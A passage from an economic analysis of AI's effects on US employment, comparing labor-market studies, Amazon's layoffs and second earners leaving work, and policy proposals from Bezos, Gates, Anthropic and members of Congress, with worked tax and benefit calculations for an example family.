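Studies also disagree because they measure exposure to AI in different ways. Some estimate what AI could do in each occupation, some record what people use it for, and others track which firms have adopted it.

Estimates of AI's effect on jobs can depend on which firms or industries are compared. Suppose one accounting firm has bought no AI tools but has stopped hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, while another uses AI every day and is hiring because it has won new clients. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would make AI look good for jobs, while comparing accounting, where AI could do much of the work, with plumbing might count the first firm's hiring freeze as an effect of AI, even though that firm doesn't use it yet. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows both kinds of measure for this reason. Fast-growing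 firms may also adopt AI sooner, which would make it look as though AI caused their growth.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people do with Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. This is almost the opposite of the payroll study, in which Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found a change in employment but not in base pay.

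The choice of measure cannot be the whole reason, because Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found much the same pattern when they used records of Claude use instead of estimates of what AI could do. Age probably matters more, because a study of whole occupations can easily miss a decline among workers in their early twenties.

The wage effect Apollo found was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, and insignificant among top earners, which is odd because AI mostly does office work. The tight labor market of 2021 and 2022 might explain some of this pattern without AI, since low-paid workers got unusually large raises then and smaller ones later.

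### McCrory's finding and Amodei's forecast

Most of this evidence fits McCrory's conclusion in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labor market. McCrory drew on 18 months of Anthropic's research, according to Lichtenberg. His main test compared workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate against workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen faster among the more exposed workers, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

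That test works well for layoffs but poorly for jobs that firms never fill. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not count toward unemployment in any occupation. McCrory could be right that AI has not pushed exposed workers into unemployment, even if it has kept some graduates from being hired into the same occupations.

The evidence since July is mixed. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes what appears to be an internal Goldman Sachs report that circulated around the start of November. The report showed higher unemployment in industries more exposed to AI, even outside technology, including finance, telecommunications and administration. If this pattern held up, it would contradict McCrory's result, but it concerns industries rather than occupations, and the Financial Times attached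 many caveats to it.

Job openings, by contrast, rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, Irwin reported. Together, those gains exceeded the net increase of 214,000 for the whole economy. But the hiring rate did not change, and Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

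None of this can settle Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment, because the forecast runs to 2030. In today's labor force, 10% would be about 17 million people, 10 million more than are unemployed now. To reach that by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month. Unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the recession that began in December 2007, so such a rise is possible, and low unemployment today is only weak evidence about 2030.

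The payroll data allow a rough check of Amodei's other figure, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. If the gap for young workers kept widening by about four points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by mid-2030. That would be a serious loss but short of half, even if AI is responsible for the whole gap. To reach Amodei's figure, the decline would have to speed up. He has reason to expect that, because AI keeps getting better at working without people, but the gap has grown fairly steadily so far.

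### Why did Amazon cut 30,000 jobs?

Amazon seems to be a clear case of a company replacing people with AI. It has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, around 10% of its white-collar workforce according to the Washington Examiner. It also plans more than $200 billion of capital spending this year, mostly on data centers.

Amazon gave a different reason for the cuts, saying it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly, a site that summarizes news articles. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that the cuts were about the company's culture and not really about AI, at least for now. But four months earlier, he had told employees that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

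Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, because investors like to hear that a business is becoming more efficient. Amazon instead played down AI's role in its own layoffs. That makes its explanation somewhat more believable, but Amazon also sells AI to other businesses, so it has a reason not to be seen replacing its own staff with AI.

Amazon's recent cuts could also be a continuing correction for its heavy hiring during the pandemic. The company had already cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. But AI now writes a good deal of software, and Jassy's message to employees shows that management was planning for a smaller staff. The Washington Examiner describes the cuts as partly due to AI.

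Companies can also cut jobs to free up money for AI, even if AI does none of the work. When Cisco announced about 4,000 job cuts this year, it said it wanted to move resources into areas such as AI infrastructure. At Amazon, if each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, cutting them would save $6 billion, or 3% of the $200 billion in spending. That is too little to pay for the data centers, but such heavy spending may still make managers look harder for savings elsewhere.

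AI was probably one of several causes, but outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed. They would need to know whether AI took over the work of the people who left, or Amazon gave it to other employees or stopped doing it.

Cuts like these attract a lot of attention but hardly affect the national figures. At a layoff rate of 1%, American employers dismiss about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. Amazon's cuts over more than a year total about 2% of that monthly figure.

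### Are second earners leaving work?

The labor force shrank by about 1 million people in the year to November, even though the adult population grew. Unemployment also fell. Both would happen if Bezos's prediction came true and unemployed people took the jobs that second earners gave up.

The number of people with jobs fell by only about 120,000 over the year, while the number of unemployed fell by about 910,000. Many second earners could still have left their jobs if other people replaced them. The low quit rate doesn't rule this out either, because a million second earners quitting over the year would have raised the monthly rate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

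The timing fits Bezos's explanation less well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of adults in the labor force has changed little since January, so most of the drop seems to have come around the turn of the year. If couples were gradually becoming able to afford living on one paycheck, they would leave the labor force gradually. A sudden drop may partly reflect new population estimates, which the bureau usually introduces at the start of a year without revising the earlier months. Retirement also takes people out of the labor force every year, and lower immigration reduces the number of new workers.

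Pay is a bigger problem for this explanation. Bezos expects partners to stop working because one paycheck will buy more, but the average hourly wage bought slightly less in November than a year earlier. There is no sign that rising prosperity is leading more second earners to stop working, and the share of couples with children in which both parents work full-time was still higher in 2025 than ten years earlier. Some second earners have surely left this year to look after children or parents, or because childcare cost too much, as they do every year.

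In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of Americans feared that they or someone they live with would lose a job to AI. A couple with that fear has good reason to keep both jobs.

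## What do the three propose for sharing the gains?

Bezos wants to cut taxes for lower earners, Gates wants to tax the machines that replace people, and Amodei's company wants government support to grow as unemployment rises. Each proposal follows from its author's forecast. Bezos expects a labor shortage, so he has little reason to plan for layoffs, and an income tax cut would not help a family that has no taxable income.

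Suppose the couple in the earlier example, who earn $70,000 and $50,000, have two children. The family would live on $70,000 whether the $50,000 earner chose to stay at home or lost the job, but most of the proposals would treat the two cases very differently.

### Bezos's income tax exemption

In his May interview with CNBC, Bezos proposed that the lower-earning half of Americans pay no federal income tax. *Jeff Bezos wants the bottom half of earners to pay zero* (Fore, 2026) puts the cutoff for that half at about $54,000 a year. These taxpayers paid 3% of all federal income tax in 2023, an average of $913 per household. With about 76 million such households, the exemption would cost roughly $70 billion a year. Bezos called that a small amount for the government and did not say who would make up the lost revenue.

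His example was a nurse in Queens who earns $75,000 and pays more than $1,000 a month in taxes. Fortune's headline turned this into a saving of $12,000 a year. Under the 2026 federal rules, a single nurse with no children who takes the standard deduction would owe:

| Federal tax on $75,000 | Per year | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | $7,670 | $639 |
| Payroll tax, for Social Security and Medicare | $5,738 | $478 |
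| Total | $13,408 | $1,117 |

Bezos's monthly figure is right only if it includes payroll tax, which his proposal would leave in place. Abolishing the nurse's income tax would save about $7,700 a year, not $12,000. The nurse also earns too much to be in the lower half, so the proposal as he worded it would save the nurse nothing.

A strict cutoff would also leave some workers worse off after a raise. A single worker earning $54,000 would owe no income tax, but after a $1,000 raise would owe about $4,400. Congress could avoid this by exempting the first $54,000 of everyone's income. The nurse would then save about $5,400, but people in the top tax bracket would save about $14,000 each, and the cost would be far more than $70 billion.

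The exemption would not help the example married couple if they lived on one paycheck, by choice or not. With two children and an income of $70,000, they would owe about $4,000 in income tax, but their $4,400 in child tax credits already cancels it. Fore notes that the bottom 40% of taxpayers pay effectively no income tax on average after such credits. The earner does pay $5,355 in payroll tax. Cutting that tax would help the family more, but it funds Social Security and Medicare.

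### Anthropic's three stages

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June that ties government support to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that keep and retrain staff | Mostly the government, with AI companies possibly contributing shares |
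| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who run out of them, rules to slow layoffs | Mostly the government |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps including a basic income or public ownership stakes | Perhaps new taxes on capital, consumption or AI |

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one that pays less. An earlier federal program for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference for up to two years. At that rate, the $50,000 earner would get $8,000 a year, before any cap, after taking a job at $34,000. Anthropic cites American evidence that such insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself, because the government spends less on unemployment benefits and collects more tax. It acknowledges that results in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

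The investment accounts would give people a share of the profits from AI. The government already opens such accounts for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them to adults, starting with young people and workers in jobs exposed to AI. It also wants the accounts to hold shares in AI companies, which the current rules don't allow.

These accounts could help a family that chose one paycheck, but only after many years. A $1,000 deposit that earns 4% a year after inflation grows to about $2,000 in 18 years. An account with the same return would need $750,000 to replace the $30,000 a year that the example couple's second job adds after costs. Anthropic says the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

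Unemployment insurance would do more for a couple after a layoff. It usually pays about half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, or $12,500 for the $50,000 earner, though many states have a lower cap. If the costs of the second job stopped at once, the family would have $82,500 in the first year instead of its usual $100,000. With 52 weeks of benefits, it would have $95,000. But a parent looking for work may have to keep paying for some childcare. A parent who quits to stay at home generally can't claim these benefits.

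Anthropic would also pay some people who have never qualified for unemployment insurance, including new workers who have looked for a job and not found one. That matters because AI's clearest effect so far may be on hiring, and a graduate who has never had a job has no former wage to insure.

The framework is least specific about the most severe stage. Anthropic lists a basic income, public investment funds and taxes on AI as possibilities, but says it is not ready to recommend any of them. Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment would begin at the second stage, and its upper end is below the 25% of 1933, so much of the forecast falls between the second and third stages.

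Relying on the unemployment rate could also delay help. If ten people in a town with a labor force of 100 lose their jobs and six of them stop looking, only four of the remaining 94 count as unemployed. The unemployment rate is then 4.3%, too low to trigger even the first stage. Anthropic also wants governments to watch pay, labor force participation and the labor share, but it does not set levels at which these would trigger support.

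Anthropic has committed $350 million, according to Amodei: $200 million for policy research and $150 million for early-career fellowships. The money may help governments choose better policies, but it could not support many people directly. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and $350 million would come to about $20 each.

### Gates's tax on tokens and robots

Gates argues that the tax system encourages replacing workers, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct a robot's full cost at once. He wants to tax robots and tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. He first proposed a robot tax in 2017, using the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*).

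Suppose an AI service can do a $50,000 job for $52,000 a year. The worker is single, and the company that sells the service makes a $10,000 profit on it.

| | Worker | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or price | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 |
| Employer's total cost | $53,825 | $52,000 |
| Worker's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax | $3,820 | $0 |
| Corporate tax on the seller's profit | $0 | $2,100 |
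| Total federal tax | $11,470 | $2,100 |

Before tax, the worker is $2,000 cheaper than the AI service. After payroll tax, the worker is $1,825 more expensive, so the employer has a reason to choose the AI service. If it does, the government loses about $9,400 a year, though taxes from the AI company's staff and suppliers would offset some of that.

The immediate deduction matters less than payroll tax, because employers deduct wages too. Suppose a robot costs $250,000 and lasts five years. A company that pays 21% corporate tax and could earn 5% on the money gains about $4,800 by deducting the whole price in the first year instead of a fifth each year. The company would pay $19,125 in payroll tax to employ a person for those five years.

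A token tax is already before the House of Representatives. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue and rise if unemployment went above 5%, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

At 3%, the tax on the $52,000 service would be $1,560. If the seller passed all of it on to the buyer, the service would cost $53,560, still $265 less than the worker. A slightly higher rate would save this job. But if the AI service cost only $20,000, the tax would have to be about 170% to make the worker cheaper. A modest tax therefore protects only jobs that AI does at nearly the same cost as a person. Gates claims only that it would slow the shift away from human labor "a little".

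The tax would also raise money, but not enough to replace many jobs. For every $100 billion of AI sales, a 3% tax would bring in $3 billion, enough to pay for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each. Gates wants the money to go to workers who lose their jobs, hours or pay, and to the places where they live, so a family that gave up a paycheck by choice would get none of it.

### Objections to taxing AI

Economists have long objected that such a tax would discourage useful investment. Pringle (2026) recalls the response to Gates's 2017 proposal in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called it a kind of "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that having fewer robots would slow growth and reduce hiring wherever robots help people do their jobs.

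Summers's objection is strongest when the machine can really do the work for less. In the example above, the worker was cheaper until payroll tax was added, so a small tax on AI would correct that distortion, while a large one would create the opposite distortion. Seamans's point applies whatever the tax rate, because a token tax makes AI more expensive whether it helps a nurse or replaces one.

Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country growing rich from AI can afford some inefficiency. He wants to exempt beneficial uses, such as those that make medicine and education cheaper. But software that lets a clinic treat more patients may also let it lay off its receptionists, so officials would struggle to decide what to exempt.

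In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni supports a robot tax but opposes a token tax because the number of tokens used does not measure lost jobs. A class of students with an AI tutor might use more tokens than a system that replaces 40 customer service workers. Token prices are also falling quickly. Etzioni cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

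The falling price is a serious problem for a fixed charge per token. A charge of $1 per million tokens would have added 5% to the price in 2022 and more than 1,400% two years later. The falling price matters less for a tax on the value of tokens, as in the House bill, because revenue can grow as long as customers' total spending on AI grows.

Collecting the tax may be harder. People can run AI models on their own laptops or buy access from companies abroad, and Etzioni argues that a tax on American services would make Chinese models look cheaper. The House bill partly addresses models that anyone can download. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. But a company that stops hiring junior workers could say that it had not cut anything.

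A robot tax would require Congress to define a robot, which is hard because dishwashers, self-checkouts and combine harvesters also do work that people used to do. A manufacturer could also relabel a robot as ordinary equipment. Congress could avoid having to define robots by cutting payroll taxes instead, or by spreading the deduction for all equipment over several years. But the slower deduction would tax all equipment more heavily, which would also discourage investment in machines that help workers.

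Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects Gates's premise. According to Pringle (2026), in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, he argues that companies hire more people as they become more productive because they want to grow, and that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. His view is close to Bezos's. Nvidia would lose sales if a tax slowed the use of AI, but if Huang is right, the tax would slow growth to address a net loss of jobs that AI would not cause.

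### Jobs reserved for people

Gates also wants society to reserve some work for people even when machines can do it, much as it keeps land undeveloped in a nature reserve. He calls this work "Human Reserved". Some jobs would stay human permanently, and he told Axios these could include childcare and jury service. Others would be protected only for a time, to help people who can't easily change careers. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old construction worker who could not be expected to find elder care work fulfilling.

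He told Axios that he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs at first, but only "in a very extreme form", and that he could not get any higher. GeekWire reports that he worked with Claude on ways to reach 40%, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to share out the remaining work.

If machines did everything else, a couple who now work ten days a week between them would have four days of work left. Each could work two days, or one could work all four while the other stayed at home. Either arrangement resembles what Bezos predicts, but it would need the same 2.5-fold rise in daily pay as Gates's two-day week. Reserving a job for a person does not by itself raise its pay.

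It would also keep some services expensive. A rule that only people may look after children, for example, would prevent any savings from using robots in childcare. Some parents might then stay at home because care cost too much, rather than because one paycheck had become enough.

Etzioni thinks the proposal overlooks a shortage of caregivers. Median pay for home care aides is $34,900 a year, and the government expects about 765,000 openings for them each year through 2034. If only people may do this work and too few will do it at that wage, the families who can pay most will get the care. Etzioni would use public money to raise caregivers' pay and let machines cover the hours when nobody is there.

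Gates has left open who would choose the reserved jobs and how to stop companies from cheating. Trade makes reserving jobs harder, because a country that keeps factory jobs for people may lose them to one that uses robots. Jobs that workers have to do in person, such as nursing, are easier to protect.

Governments could also spread work among more people without reserving particular jobs. Anil Gupta, a business professor at the University of Maryland, favors a four-day week if displacement grows, though he sees no sign of disruption in hiring yet, according to UMD-Smith's *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026).

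### A basic income or a job

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Anthropic lists it as a possibility for the most severe stage. It is the only measure discussed here that would pay both versions of the example family the same amount.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a payment of $15,000 a year for each person, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. The table shows what the couple and their two children might receive in the first year, before any new taxes to fund the payments.

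| Measure | Partner at home by choice | Partner has lost the $50,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Bezos's income tax exemption | $0 | $0 |
| Wage insurance, after taking a $34,000 job | $0 | $8,000 |
| Unemployment insurance for 26 weeks | $0 | $12,500 |
| Unemployment insurance for 52 weeks | $0 | $25,000 |
| Basic income of $15,000 per person | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The parents' half of the basic income, $30,000, would replace everything the second job adds to their budget, so the family could live on one paycheck without waiting for a 43% raise. People who received $1,000 a month in the earlier trial cut their work only slightly, but a permanent payment of this size could have a larger effect.

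The cost would be more than $5 trillion a year, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. Paying for it with money from existing programs would hurt many people who rely on them. For example, $15,000 is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit. Higher taxes could fund it instead, but many two-earner couples without children would probably pay more in tax than they received.

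Gene Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, objects to a basic income even if the country could afford one. Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, argues that work gives people purpose and social connection, and that the country needs millions more people to look after children, the elderly and people with disabilities. He would use the gains from AI to pay for those jobs.

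He puts the cost of basic income plans at $3 trillion to $3.6 trillion a year. For about $1 trillion less, he writes, the government could fund or subsidize 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each and still pay for child allowances, wage bonuses, and training or wage insurance. The program would still be very large, since the jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion.

Public opinion leans toward Sperling's view. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% thought a world where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity. More respondents chose a guaranteed public job (39%) than a universal payment (31%) as the way people should get an income in such a world.

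Two public jobs programs of the 1930s offer a precedent. Each employed about 3 million people when the labor force was about 50 million. A program on that scale today would employ about 10 million people, roughly the number who would join the unemployed if the unemployment rate rose to 10%. At Sperling's $75,000 per job, it would cost $750 billion a year.

A guaranteed job would help the partner who was laid off, but it would not make it easier for a parent to choose to stay home. A parent looking after two small children does much the same work as a daycare employee, but only the employee would get a wage from a jobs program. Sperling also wants to support other kinds of economic contribution, and a child allowance could reach both families if the government paid it to parents at home. But a policy that protects paid work for its own sake favors keeping the second paycheck, which Bezos thinks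 families will be glad to give up.

### What AI could do to the federal budget

Faster growth would help the government pay for some of this, but less than one might expect if the income went mainly to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimated how four scenarios would affect federal debt if Congress changed nothing. Without extra growth from AI, the Congressional Budget Office expects debt to rise from 101% of annual economic output in 2026 to 175% in thirty years.

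| Scenario | Extra output after 30 years | Loss of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone | 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Rising inequality | 16% | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs appear | 16% | 2% | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Lasting job losses | 35% | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

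Debt is lower when the richest fifth get the gains because they pay higher tax rates. In the last scenario, the economy grows much more, yet debt is no lower. Dynan and colleagues assume the government would collect only about 15% of the extra income from capital, compared with the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on all their income. If the richest fifth earned the same extra income from both work and capital, debt would fall to about 81%, below today's level.

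This supports Gates's concern that a tax system built on wages will raise too little if machines do more of the work. But it is also a reason to tax capital income in general instead of singling out AI. A higher tax on capital gains would reach the profits from AI without requiring anyone to define a token or a robot. The usual drawback is that higher taxes on capital discourage investment and can push it abroad.

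Even the improvement in the first scenario could disappear. Most of it comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, not from higher tax revenue. For example, Social Security raises existing retirees' benefits in line with prices, so retirees would fall behind workers whose pay was growing faster. If Congress raised benefits to keep up with wages, much of the saving would be gone.

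None of the scenarios is nearly as severe as the one Amodei warns about. In the worst one, unemployment is only 2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be and labor force participation is 4 points lower, and both changes take three decades. Dynan and colleagues leave out the future Bezos describes, in which most people earn more and many choose to work less. They call it the most optimistic case for workers and think it would create little demand for new policies.

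Moving to one paycheck would still reduce tax revenue. The example couple and their employers now pay about $24,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes on the couple's $120,000. If the first paycheck rose to $100,000 and the second earner stopped working, those taxes would fall to about $18,500 under today's rules. The family would live as well as before, but the government would collect almost a quarter less in these taxes. Exempting more families from income tax, as Bezos proposes, would reduce revenue further.

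### Bills in Congress

Several of these ideas are now in bills. The House token tax would fund a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, to create jobs in areas such as housing construction, childcare and elder care. This combines Gates's tax with a jobs program much like Sperling's. The House bill would impose its tax right away, whereas Anthropic suggests taxing AI only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Osmonbekov reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about whether they support such taxes.

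Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public a stake in them through shares. A fund holding those shares would pay dividends and help finance housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For every $1 trillion of shares in the fund, a 4% annual payout would give each American about $120, or less than $500 for a family of four. The fund would have to be worth many trillions of dollars before its dividends could replace a paycheck.

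Senator Ron Wyden's bill is much closer to Anthropic's second stage. It would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported on October 23. Senator Mark Kelly would also increase unemployment benefits and fund programs for workers, using taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies, according to Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

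The bipartisan proposals are smaller. Senators from both parties want the government to track layoffs linked to AI and study a program to retrain workers quickly. In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit for companies that train their staff to use AI. It would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would help people keep up with changes in their jobs but do little for those who have already lost them.

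Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
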